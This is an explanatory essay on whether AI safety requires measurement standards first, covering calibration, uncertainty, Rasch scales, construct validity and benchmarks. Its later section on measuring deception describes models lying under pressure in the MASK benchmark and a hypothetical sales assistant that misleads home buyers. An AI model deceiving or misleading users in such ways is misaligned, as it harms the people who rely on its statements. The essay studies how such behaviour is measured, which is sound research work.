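# Does safe AI need measurement standards first? The argument, and the record of medical devices, aviation and nuclear power

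## What a measurement standard is

Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with units, the comparison of instruments against trusted references, and how far a result may be off. Some researchers and standards bodies argue that artificial intelligence (AI) needs this foundation because developers cannot engineer an AI system to be safe until they can measure its properties in agreed ways. Others reply that the field must first agree on what its concepts mean, or that the failures people fear most are too rare to measure. A further group thinks that standards grow out of working practice and seldom come before it. People on all sides use the word "standard" for quite different things, so it is the first term to define.

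### Three things called standards

A shop scale reads correctly at 1 kg because somebody compared it, directly or through other weights, with a kilogram they had reason to trust. That trusted kilogram is a measurement standard. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in which eight international organisations maintain a common vocabulary for measurement, defines a *measurement standard* as a realisation of a quantity's definition, with a stated value and uncertainty, that is used as a reference. One of its examples is a 1 kg mass with an uncertainty of 3 micrograms, or three parts in a billion. A standard can also be a caesium clock, a resistor, or a set of solutions with certified amounts of the hormone cortisol in human serum.

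A documentary standard is a written, agreed text about how to make, test or manage something. For example, the standard for A4 paper sets the sheet at 210 by 297 millimetres, so one company's paper fits another company's printer. Checking a sheet against the text requires a ruler, and the ruler depends on a measurement standard for length. Other documentary standards cover things that aren't measured, such as staff training or record-keeping. French, as JCGM points out, uses *étalon* for a measurement standard, such as the reference kilogram, and *norme* for a documentary standard.

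A safety target is a number that a regulator or designer aims for. For example, the maker of a smoke alarm might decide that it should fail to sound in no more than one fire in a hundred. Anyone can set such a target, even if no test exists to confirm that it has been met, and lower failure rates are harder to confirm.

Confusing these leads to bad arguments. Two laboratories can follow a committee's published testing procedure exactly and still get different answers because they have no common reference to check their instruments against. A regulator can also announce a strict target without learning how dangerous anything is.

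### From a quantity to a result

Measurement begins with a decision about what to measure. Metrologists call this quantity the measurand. JCGM's entry for *measurand* defines it as the quantity someone intends to measure, which may differ from the one the instrument responds to. For example, if the measurand is a steel rod's length at 20 °C but the room is at 23 °C, the reading will be slightly too long (by about 0.035 mm for a one-metre rod). Physicists know how steel expands, so the reading is easy to correct. Without that knowledge, the reading would still give the rod's length at 23 °C, but not the measurand.

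JCGM's entry for *measurement* also requires a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system operated according to that procedure. The definition includes counting but not sorting things by properties that have no size or order, such as blood group.

JCGM defines calibration as a process with two steps. First, someone compares an instrument's readings with the known values of measurement standards, accounting for the uncertainty in both. Then they use the relation between the two to convert later readings into results. If a kitchen scale shows 1,004 g with a trusted kilogram on it, the owner knows to subtract 4 g from readings near that weight. Turning a screw until the display shows 1,000 g is a separate operation called adjustment.

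Few people can compare their scale directly with a national kilogram, so calibrations form chains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a typical one. An instrument company sends its reference instrument to NIST, which returns it with a report of results and uncertainty. The company uses that instrument to maintain a working standard, which it uses to calibrate the units it sells. After a suitable interval, the customer sends the unit back for recalibration. A result at the end of such a chain has *metrological traceability*. JCGM's entry for the term requires that the chain be documented and unbroken, and that each calibration in it contribute to the stated uncertainty.

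National measurement institutes are at the top of these chains. Each keeps its country's measurement standards and links them to the International System of Units. Owning an instrument calibrated by one of these institutes is not enough to claim traceability. Possolo, Bruce and Watters (2021) write in *Metrological Traceability Frequently Asked Questions and NIST Policy* that the provider of a result must document the measurement process and describe the whole chain, and the user must judge whether the claim is valid. They also warn that traceability does not guarantee fitness for purpose. A bathroom scale may have an unbroken chain to the national kilogram and still be useless for weighing out a drug. JCGM adds that traceability does not rule out mistakes either.

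In everyday terms, uncertainty is the stated range within which the true value is believed to lie, together with a level of confidence. JCGM defines *measurement uncertainty* more cautiously, as a non-negative number that describes the spread of values people attribute to the measurand, given the information they have. That information comes partly from the scatter of repeated measurements and partly from other sources, such as a calibration certificate, a handbook or experience with similar instruments. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists call "the GUM", gives the general rules for combining it. Uncertainty expresses how much doubt remains after all known corrections, whereas error is how far a result actually is from the true value, which nobody knows exactly.

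Metrologists still argue about the definition of measurement uncertainty. JCGM's minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to replace the mathematical wording with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Of about 450 people who gave their opinion at a webinar in July 2025, two thirds favoured the change, but half wanted more justification for it. The working groups could not agree, so the draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition keeps the old wording. Laboratories kept calibrating instruments throughout, so a field can evidently measure well while its members dispute the definition of a central term, at least when its practices are already in place.

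### A chain in numbers

Suppose a chain has three links. The company's reference instrument carries a relative uncertainty of 0.01%, the working standard adds 0.1%, and the customer's own instrument adds 0.5%. If the links are independent of each other and each affects the result in proportion, the uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.01² + 0.1² + 0.5²) = √(0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.25) = √0.2601 ≈ 0.51%

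The total is barely larger than the uncertainty of the last link alone, because the uncertainties are squared before they are added. The customer's instrument is five times as uncertain as the working standard, so it contributes twenty-five times as much to the sum. Money spent on improving the other links would therefore do little to reduce the total. If the national institute eliminated its 0.01%, the total would still round to 0.51%. If the customer bought an instrument with half the uncertainty, 0.25%, the total would fall to 0.27%.

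On a reading of 1,000 g, 0.51% is 5.1 g. If the possible values follow a bell curve, the convention in NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* gives about 68% confidence that the true weight lies between 994.9 and 1,005.1 g. Doubling the range raises the confidence to about 95%.

If a common cause pushed all three links in the same direction, their uncertainties would add up to 0.61%. This is close to the total for independent links because one link has a much larger uncertainty than the others. With three equal links of 0.5%, the total would be 0.87% if they were independent and 1.5% if they were fully dependent.

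### Failure rate and probability of failure on demand

Safety engineers mostly want to know how often something goes wrong, and they express this in two ways, depending on how the thing works.

The failure rate is the number of failures per hour of operation, and it suits equipment that runs continuously. If a thousand pumps run for a thousand hours each and five of them fail, the estimated rate is five failures in a million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

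Engineers measure the reliability of a protective system, which sits idle until needed, by its probability of failure on demand. This is the chance that the system does not work when needed, and it has no unit of time. The smoke alarm's target of one missed fire in a hundred is a probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

The inspection interval connects the two measures. Suppose an alarm develops hidden faults at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, about one in eleven years, and its owner tests it at regular intervals and repairs any fault at once. A fault then goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly the failure rate times half the interval. Yearly testing (every 8,760 hours) gives a probability of 0.044, which misses the target by a wide margin, while monthly testing gives 0.0037, which meets it. The same device is safer when its owner tests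 it more often, which a figure for the hardware alone would not show.

Both measures divide a count by another quantity, so in principle anyone can estimate them by watching and counting. Clocks measure the hours and are traceable, but counting failures also requires a firm rule for what qualifies as a failure. That rule is obvious for a pump that has stopped, but harder to set for an AI system that gives subtly bad advice.

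### What an AI evaluation reports

An AI evaluation tests an AI model or system and reports a result. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Commonly, the evaluator gives a model hundreds of questions or tasks, a grader marks each response as a pass or a fail, and the evaluator publishes the percentage of passes. The grader may be an answer key, a person, a program that runs the code the model wrote, or another AI model. Safety evaluations often report instead how frequently a model did something it should not have done.

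Suppose a model passes 164 questions out of 200 and the evaluator reports 82%. The count is fine, but it is hard to say what it measures. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, write that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. A developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark recorded only how accurately it answered a set of mathematics problems. A test has construct validity if it captures the concept in its name. In terms of the steel rod example, the evaluator has a reading but does not know what correction would give the measurand.

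Even with the measurand settled, most of the chain behind a weighing has no counterpart behind a benchmark score. The nearest thing to the kilogram at the top of the chain is the answer key. This works well for arithmetic, but when the question is whether a reply is dangerous, the key is somebody's judgement, and it rarely comes with a certified value and a stated uncertainty as the cortisol solutions do. Metrology itself had few tools for such judgements, since "dangerous" and "harmless" are labels and the third edition of its vocabulary treats labels as outside measurement. The draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, has a new chapter on them. It calls the assigning of such labels "examination" and includes terms for the standards, calibration, traceability and uncertainty of examinations. The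 entries come mainly from clinical laboratories.

Evaluators often skip calibration as well, which can leave a large error in the score that they have no way of noticing. Suppose another AI model graded the 200 answers and passed 82% of them. To calibrate this grader, the evaluator would first test it on answers that experts had already marked. They might find that it passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in five. If the true share of right answers is p, the grader passes p + 0.2 × (1 − p) of all answers. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives p = 0.775, so the corrected score is 77.5%, rather than the 82% the evaluator would have published without calibration.

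The score is also uncertain because the 200 questions are a sample of all those the evaluator could have asked. Even with a perfect grader, sampling alone gives a standard uncertainty of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or 2.7 percentage points, so a rival model that scores 85% on another 200 such questions is not clearly better. Correcting for the faulty grader raises the uncertainty to 3.4 points, which still excludes doubt about the "one in five" and the effect of wording the questions differently. Keller and colleagues note that some published results omit error bars altogether, and many reports that compare models ignore uncertainty. Many evaluations also lack a baseline, such as a human expert's score on the same task, without which a reader can hardly tell whether 82% is good.

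The measurement institutes know about the gap. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) writes in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that the physical measurement infrastructure has existed for over a century, but its digital counterpart has not. The working group in charge of the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. JCGM reports that one of its conclusions was that metrologists and AI researchers still need a shared terminology.

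Better references, calibrations and statements of uncertainty would improve AI testing. The dispute is over whether such measurement standards must exist before anyone can engineer safe AI.

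## The case for setting measurement standards first

In *Avoiding AI Armageddon with metrologically-oriented psychometrics*, a paper for a 2017 metrology congress, Barney and Fisher call measurement a "foundational element" of a science of safe AI. Both specialize in psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and attitudes. They argue from risk management that a company has to match its precautions to the size and likelihood of each danger, and that it cannot do so without instruments to measure it. They blame the collapse of the energy company Enron on a lack of measurements that could have revealed its unethical culture, and the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers on poor visibility of market risks. They name no company that such measurements saved, so these cases illustrate the argument more than they support it.

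Barney and Fisher proposed measuring the people, teams and organisations that build AI systems, rather than the systems themselves, because human mistakes and lapses of ethics can end up in the product. For example, they would test computer scientists' moral reasoning, which the US Department of Labor's description of the job did not explicitly include. They would also assess whether team members catch each other's errors, and an organisation's culture and leadership. They acknowledged that they had not tested the approach on AI organisations. Both listed companies as their affiliations, and they described three patent-pending mobile apps they were developing to assess and coach people.

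### From risk to a common reference

Without a shared measurement standard, developers can't reliably compare AI safeguards tested by different laboratories. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards, a filter that blocks dangerous replies or a second AI model that reviews them. One laboratory reports that the filter cut harmful replies from 8% to 4%, and another reports that the reviewer cut them from 3% to 2%. The filter halved the rate and the reviewer cut it by only a third, but the second laboratory may have used a stricter grader, or subtler attacks that any safeguard would struggle to stop. In that case, the reviewer could be the better choice.

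Risk management consists largely of comparing one remedy with another, this year's model with last year's, or a system with a legal limit. Each comparison needs numbers that mean the same thing on both sides. Without a shared reference, such as a set of attacks of known difficulty and a grader with a known error rate, nobody can convert one laboratory's numbers into another's. On this view, agreed references have to come first, because until they exist engineers cannot reliably tell whether a change has made a system safer.

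The developer could compare both safeguards without an outside reference by trying them on the same attacks with the same grader. The argument is strongest where nobody can run the tests side by side, as when the results come from different years or a regulator sets one limit for everybody. In *Proper Measurement is "Universally Reproducible"*, Fisher urges psychometricians to spend less effort inventing new units and more spreading common ones.

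Supporters also appeal to history. *Metrology, psychometrics, and new horizons for innovation* (2017), also by Fisher, attributes much of the success of science to networks of traceable instruments. Hoffmann, in *Getting the Measure of AI*, writes for NPL that metrology laid the foundations for safe aviation and pharmaceuticals. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that because no instrument enters clinical practice without calibration, clinical AI should meet an equivalent standard. The claim that standards must come *first* depends largely on this history, and it can be checked against the records of those industries.

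### The Rasch model

Barney and Fisher ask for "linear" measures, in which a unit stands for the same amount everywhere on the scale. Percentages on a test do not have this property, since going from 89% to 99% may take far more improvement than going from 50% to 60%. To get it, they rely on a model by Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who worked on educational tests. The model gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale:

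probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding on it. The chance is 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, 88% if by two units, and 27% if ability falls one unit short.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the model, they equal e^(ability − difficulty), so their logarithm is ability minus difficulty. If Ann has an ability of 2 and Ben an ability of 1, their log-odds differ by (2 − difficulty) − (1 − difficulty) = 1. The difficulty cancels, so the difference is the same on every item.

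| Item difficulty | Ann's chance | Ben's chance | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% | 15 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 | 1 |
| 3 | 27% | 12% | 15 | 1 |

An examiner can also work out the difficulties without knowing anyone's ability. If two items are one unit apart, the model predicts that 73% of the people who got exactly one of them right will have got the easier one, whatever their ability. The examiner can therefore calibrate the items on any group. Rasch (1961), in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, made it a general requirement that a comparison of two people should not depend on which items the examiner used, and that a comparison of two items should not depend on who answered them. Rasch saw a parallel with the way physicists had made mass and force measurable.

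The model appeals to metrologists because it allows something like a calibration chain. One laboratory calibrates a large bank of items, and other laboratories can draw different items from it and still report abilities on the same scale. Barney and Fisher quote Leslie Pendrill, a former chair of the European association of national metrology institutes, who called the approach "specifically metrological".

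All this holds only if people's answers fit the model. Some items may separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. The log-odds are then the item's sharpness times (ability − difficulty), so Ann and Ben are two units apart on an item with a sharpness of 2 and half a unit apart on one with a sharpness of 0.5. The Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* describes a long dispute over whether to keep such items. Rasch's followers discard them because they think these items don't measure the same thing as the rest. Other statisticians keep them and add sharpness to the model, which describes the data better but loses the simple cancelling.

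The textbook applies both approaches to AI models, since a benchmark produces the same kind of table of right and wrong answers as a school exam. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index belongs to the same family of methods. Unlike students, though, many AI models give the same answer every time when their randomness is turned off, so a 73% chance has to refer to a range of similar questions rather than repeated attempts at one. Their abilities can also change abruptly with each release, which makes it harder to keep a calibration valid.

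### A benchmark as an instrument

Three Google researchers, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), made this case for AI systems in *Metrology for AI*. They pointed out that scientists report a length along with the precision of the instrument, whereas AI researchers often compared systems on a benchmark without asking how small a difference it could detect. They examined WordSim-353, a popular benchmark of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 10. An AI system rates the same pairs, and its score is usually the rank correlation between its ratings and the human averages. A score of 1 means that both put the pairs in the same order.

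The human raters disagreed a good deal. Their ratings of a word pair had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on average, and for *precedent* and *antecedent* some gave 0 and others 9.5. Welty and colleagues took four systems with published scores between 0.739 and 0.841 and compared each with individual raters instead of the raters' average. The results varied so much from rater to rater that no two systems differed significantly. If two systems were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed between them would still appear 19% to 72% of the time, depending on the pair.

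The researchers also scored the same systems against two new sets of human ratings for the same word pairs. The best system's score fell from 0.841 to 0.748 on one set and 0.670 on the other, which is lower than the worst system's original score. Only the human ratings were different. The average rating for *Arafat* and *peace*, for example, dropped from 6.73 to 1.19, probably because the news had changed since the first ratings.

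These reruns are better evidence than the significance test. The test treated each system's results as if they came from a separate group of raters, but the same people rated all four systems. Treating them as separate makes real differences harder to detect. The systems also came out in the same order all three times, so the benchmark could probably rank them. But its scores were not comparable between sets of raters. A new system that scored 0.70 on the last rerun would beat all four there, yet anyone who compared it with the original scores would rank it last, a mistake that a shared reference would prevent.

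Others have since made the same demand. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) called for a research community devoted to "model metrology", and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) regards a benchmark result as incomplete without figures on how far the raters agreed. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* adds that test results are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions if people lack confidence in the test's rigour.

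### What the numbers allow

Engineers in other fields have powerful methods for calculating risk, but these methods work only with certain kinds of numbers. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI evaluation should produce such numbers and compares its current state to the Wild West.

Perrier distinguishes direct from indirect measurement. An engineer can measure a chip's voltage or energy use with a calibrated instrument and, with access to the model, can read its weights, the numbers set by training. But the engineer has to infer a capability such as reasoning from behaviour, for example from the model's success on a set of tasks. The direct measurements are precise, but it is hard to predict a model's behaviour from its billions of weights. Traceability is therefore easiest to achieve for quantities that, on their own, reveal little about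 safety.

Perrier also sorts AI measurements into four types of scale, which determine what calculations make sense.

| Scale | AI example | What makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Type of model architecture | Sorting and counting |
| Ordinal | Rank on a leaderboard | Saying which is higher |
| Interval | Ability in a Rasch-type model | Comparing differences, averaging |
| Ratio | Training time, energy use | Saying "twice as much" |

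Ignoring the type of scale can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a committee grades incidents from 1 (trivial) to 4 (disastrous). System A has had one incident of grade 1 and one of grade 4, an average of 2.5. System B has had two of grade 2, so its average is 2 and it looks safer. But the grades show only an order, and the committee could just as well have numbered them 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. System B's average would then be 3, and system A would look safer because its average would still be 2.5.

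Even a perfect Rasch scale has an arbitrary zero point, so a model with an ability of 2 is not twice as able as one with an ability of 1. An engineer needs a ratio scale, such as accidents per million uses, to say that a safeguard halves the expected harm. The engineer would also have to observe how ability relates to accidents. Perrier proposes a programme for this kind of work but has not yet tried it on actual systems.

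### Smaller safety margins

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists research priorities that came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. According to its passage on risk assessment, better metrology would reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins, make comparisons between AI systems more reliable, and show more precisely when a system has reached a risk threshold.

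Suppose a regulator bans any AI system that gives dangerous help in more than 10% of attempts by a skilled attacker, and wants 95% confidence that a system is below the limit. If the test has a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points, the margin is 1.645 × 3, or about 5 points, so the measured rate must be no higher than about 5%. With an uncertainty of 1 point, the margin shrinks to about 1.6 points, and a measured rate of 8% would pass. The developer could then release a system that would have failed the less precise test. The developer avoids a precaution that the limit did not require, though the system itself is no safer.

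The margin covers only the uncertainty that the tester has counted. The same passage in the *Singapore Consensus* says that existing tests often have weak construct validity and are poor guides to behaviour in real use. The 3-point margin accounts for neither problem. A laboratory could reduce its stated uncertainty to 1 point by asking more questions of the same kind. If those questions measured the wrong thing, the narrower margin would let through dangerous systems that the wider one happened to stop.

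The *Singapore Consensus* makes a weaker claim than Barney and Fisher do. It lists metrology as one of seven topics in risk assessment, and that passage does not suggest that other safety work must wait for metrology.

### What the argument takes for granted

Measurement requires a stable quantity. Perrier hypothesises that one exists, and successful measurement would support the hypothesis. But an AI system may be better than its rival at programming and worse at law, in which case no single ranking of ability exists. Its behaviour may also depend on the context, and its developer may update it between two tests. Researchers can use the Rasch model to check the assumption of a single scale, because the model will fit badly if the answers do not line up on one. Standards need not use a single scale. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes separate trust standards for different uses of AI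 and rejects a universal trust score as too crude.

Laboratories must also be able to share the reference. Unlike a kilogram, a public set of questions may lose its value as people use it, because AI models can learn published questions during training. A scale's meaning may also change when AI models take over the grading. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested this with social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness, using a ten-question form and a Rasch scale. They had nine language models answer the same questions about 5,990 of the comments and built a second scale from the models' answers alone.

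The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but at the severe end the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. A moderator could use either scale to rank comments, but could not swap one for the other in a rule that removes everything above a certain score. The models also agreed well about violence even though the steps between their answer options did not rise in the proper order, so laboratories cannot assume that a scale works just because the graders agree.

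Finally, someone has to establish how a score relates to harm. Doctors know roughly what a body temperature of 41 °C does to a patient, but AI testers have little comparable knowledge about benchmark scores. Many benchmarks even lack an agreed basis for what they call safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of those it reviewed based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Calibrating those questions, however well, would not show a regulator whether a system could do any of these things. Barney and Fisher's own proposal relies on an even less direct connection, between a computer scientist's score in moral reasoning and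 the behaviour of a system that the scientist helped to build, and they had no data on it.

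## The case for agreeing on concepts before units

Companies that test driverless cars can count exactly how often a human driver takes over from the computer. But the count is a poor guide to safety, because a car that keeps to quiet, sunny streets needs fewer takeovers than a better car in heavy traffic. Calibration would not fix this, since the count is already accurate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a reporting system can measure an event accurately and still fail to measure the ability that people infer from it.

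Researchers who borrow methods from social science think much of AI safety is in this position. People disagree about what "deception", "harm" and "reasoning" mean, so a precise and repeatable score may measure something other than what its readers have in mind. On this view, evaluators have to settle what these terms mean before a unit or a reference is useful.

### From a broad concept to a score

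In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues compare the evaluation of generative AI, which produces text or images, with the measurement of democracy or ideology. Social scientists have measured such things for over fifty years without any instrument that reads them directly. Wallach and colleagues adapt a scheme with four levels that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001:

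- The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word.
- The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, with a list of observable signs and a rule for combining them.
- The *measurement instrument* is whatever produces the numbers, such as a set of prompts, instructions for human raters and a scoring rule.
- The *measurements* are the resulting scores.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Raters then count those signs in a system's replies. Members of the groups might object that the list omits slurs, or the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Repeating the test would never reveal these omissions, because every rater would use the same incomplete list and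 their counts could agree perfectly.

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes such problems as "slippage" between the levels.

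### Two meanings of "the model deceives users"

People use "deceive" for telling lies, for misleading someone with true statements, and for keeping quiet about a defect. AI researchers also define deception in quite different ways. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) includes any behaviour that gives people false beliefs and benefits the system, whatever goes on inside it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes cases by cause, separating a model that repeats a common misconception from one that chooses a falsehood because it will mislead.

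Suppose two AI assistants sell houses with damp cellars, and both have read the survey. Assistant A tells 10 buyers in 100 that the cellar is dry, and 8 of them believe it. Assistant B never says anything false, but it changes the subject to the garden whenever the cellar comes up, and 30 buyers in 100 come to believe, wrongly, that the cellar is dry.

| Level | Deceiving as lying | Deceiving as misleading |
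|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people call deceiving | Everything people call deceiving |
| Systematised concept | The assistant states something it believes to be false | The conversation leaves the buyer with a false belief |
| Instrument | Ask the assistant about the cellar in a neutral setting, and compare its answer with what it told buyers | Ask buyers about the cellar before and after, and compare their answers with the survey |
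| Score of assistant A | 10% | 8% |
| Score of assistant B | 0% | 30% |

Assistant B is better if deceiving means lying, and assistant A is better if it means misleading. With 10,000 conversations for each assistant, the standard uncertainty of every score would be below half a percentage point, but the rankings would still conflict. A buyer would probably care more about being misled, while an engineer who relies on a system's reports about its own work might worry more about lies.

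Both kinds of instrument exist. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lying. It puts a model under pressure to make a false statement, for example by having it write as a company's spokesperson, and separately asks it about the same fact in neutral terms. It records a lie if the model's neutral answers are consistent and the model contradicts them under pressure.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to give more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). A developer who defined honesty as getting facts right would conclude that larger models tend to be more honest, while one who defined it as not contradicting one's own beliefs would conclude that they tend to be less honest. Ren and colleagues note that developers have confused the two definitions, and cite a 2023 document in which the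 AI company Anthropic described its honesty tests as checks for accurate information.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a count of false statements with "belief misalignment", which tracks how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. Of the four kinds of dialogue tested, a bargaining game scored highest for false statements (0.40) but lowest for misalignment (0.36). Appeals for charity scored lowest for false statements (0.17) and highest for misalignment (0.51). These scores are averages for situations rather than for systems, individual results varied widely, and an AI model played the listener. They show that the two measures can rank situations differently, but not how much they would differ with real buyers.

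### Evidence for a definition and for a test

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity. Evaluators can use them to ask whether a definition fits the concept and, separately, whether a test fits the definition.

*Face validity* means that the definition or test looks reasonable to the people who examine it. *Content validity* means that the definition covers the important parts of the concept and the test covers the definition. MASK deliberately leaves out omissions, so assistant B would do well on it. It also includes some prompts in which a user asks the model for text that could mislead a third party. A user who asks for a false press release is not deceived by it, so a lie in response to such a prompt is weak evidence that a model deceives users.

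Content validity also depends on what counts as a model's belief. Ren and colleagues count an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently when not under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that contradicts itself when speaking as a company's spokesperson may be lying, or it may have interpreted the user's prompt as a request to play that role. Evaluators have to decide how to classify such cases before they can count them.

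A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same concept. Ren and colleagues questioned the model GPT-4o again after removing the pressure, and its answers about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's result in 83.6% of the clear cases. A test has *discriminant validity* if its score does not simply follow some other property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates both with mathematics. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together, and that shared pattern should be distinct from the pattern for other abilities. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that some mathematics scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, although that frequency should have nothing to do with reasoning.

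*Hypothesis validity* and *predictive validity* concern how the score relates to facts outside the test. For instance, if misled buyers are known to complain more, an assistant with a higher deception score should attract more complaints. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure. For example, a developer who trained assistant A to make fewer false statements might end up with something like assistant B.

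Abdulhai and colleagues checked measures of deception against human judgment. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were, and their ratings correlated more closely with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the count of false statements (0.61). The size of the change in the listener's beliefs, in either direction, correlated at 0.74, but 60 dialogues are too few to rank it reliably below misalignment. Even a much larger survey would show only what the raters mean by "deceptive", and a regulator might have good reasons to define the word differently.

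*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity belongs to the claim someone makes from a test, not to the test itself. A high score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence of expert-level reasoning. The paper calls something directly observable, such as accuracy on a particular textbook, a *criterion*, and an abstract property, such as reasoning, a *construct*. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator observed. For example, "assistant A made a false statement about the cellar in 10% of conversations" needs little beyond a careful count, while "assistant A is deceptive" needs most of the evidence above.

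### How well benchmarks define their terms

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Of the 445 benchmarks, 53% came with evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

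Bean and colleagues also show how people can draw wrong conclusions from a sound test. Problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, use easy numbers because contestants may not use calculators, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. They examine one benchmark, GSM8K, in more detail and find it generally valid for its literal content, school-level word problems. Its creators also recommended it for probing "informal reasoning", but the review finds its validity for this broader use less clear. Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind, so they had probably learned some of the originals during training.

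The review's findings are somewhat uncertain, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. Even so, the experts' disagreements cannot explain a gap this large. Keller and colleagues at CAISI see the same problem, so the dispute is mainly over what to do first.

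### Measuring first and defining later

Metrologists can reply that physical scientists did not wait for perfect concepts either. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) supports them with examples such as thermometers and car safety. The makers of thermometers learned more about temperature by trying to calibrate them. The car industry at first concentrated on drivers' mistakes and responded with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. As accidents kept rising, attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the car itself, and in Europe this idea later grew to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

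Something similar happens in AI testing. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) notes that checking a measure can reveal an ambiguous definition. Ren and colleagues worked out some of their rules while building MASK. For example, they excluded prompts that present "new evidence", because a model that then changes its answer may have changed its mind rather than lied. Wallach and colleagues accept that evaluators will often return to a definition after trying to apply it.

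Salaudeen and colleagues go further and accept that a test can be useful even if nobody agrees on what it measures. If Olympiad scores reliably predict performance in college algebra, a college can use them without deciding whether they reflect reasoning or the recognition of familiar patterns. A regulator could likewise use any test that predicted complaints from misled buyers. This works only where somebody can observe the outcomes and compare them with the scores, which is hard for new kinds of harm and even harder for rare ones.

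Those who want to agree on concepts first can answer with the history of crashworthiness. Engineers could measure how badly a car injures a pedestrian, but deciding whether that injury should count towards the car's safety required a judgement about whose injuries mattered. Weidinger and colleagues themselves write that "evaluations are not neutral", because choosing what to test favours some problems over others.

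Ratings of harm raise the same difficulty. Suppose 20% of younger raters and 60% of older raters call a reply harmful. An evaluator who gives the two groups equal weight will report 40%. Asking more people would make all three figures more precise but would not show whether 40% is the right figure for an assistant whose customers are mostly old. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* calls the disagreement between groups "signal, not noise" in such cases.

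The rejoinder shows that better instruments cannot settle every dispute about a concept, but measurement does not have to wait until everybody agrees. Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to state a definition openly so that others can challenge it, which demands much less than consensus. One laboratory could count lies and another could count misled buyers, each with its own reference cases and stated uncertainty, as long as neither published its result simply as "deception". A legislator could then require assistants to disclose known defects, and testers could count how often the assistants fail to do so.

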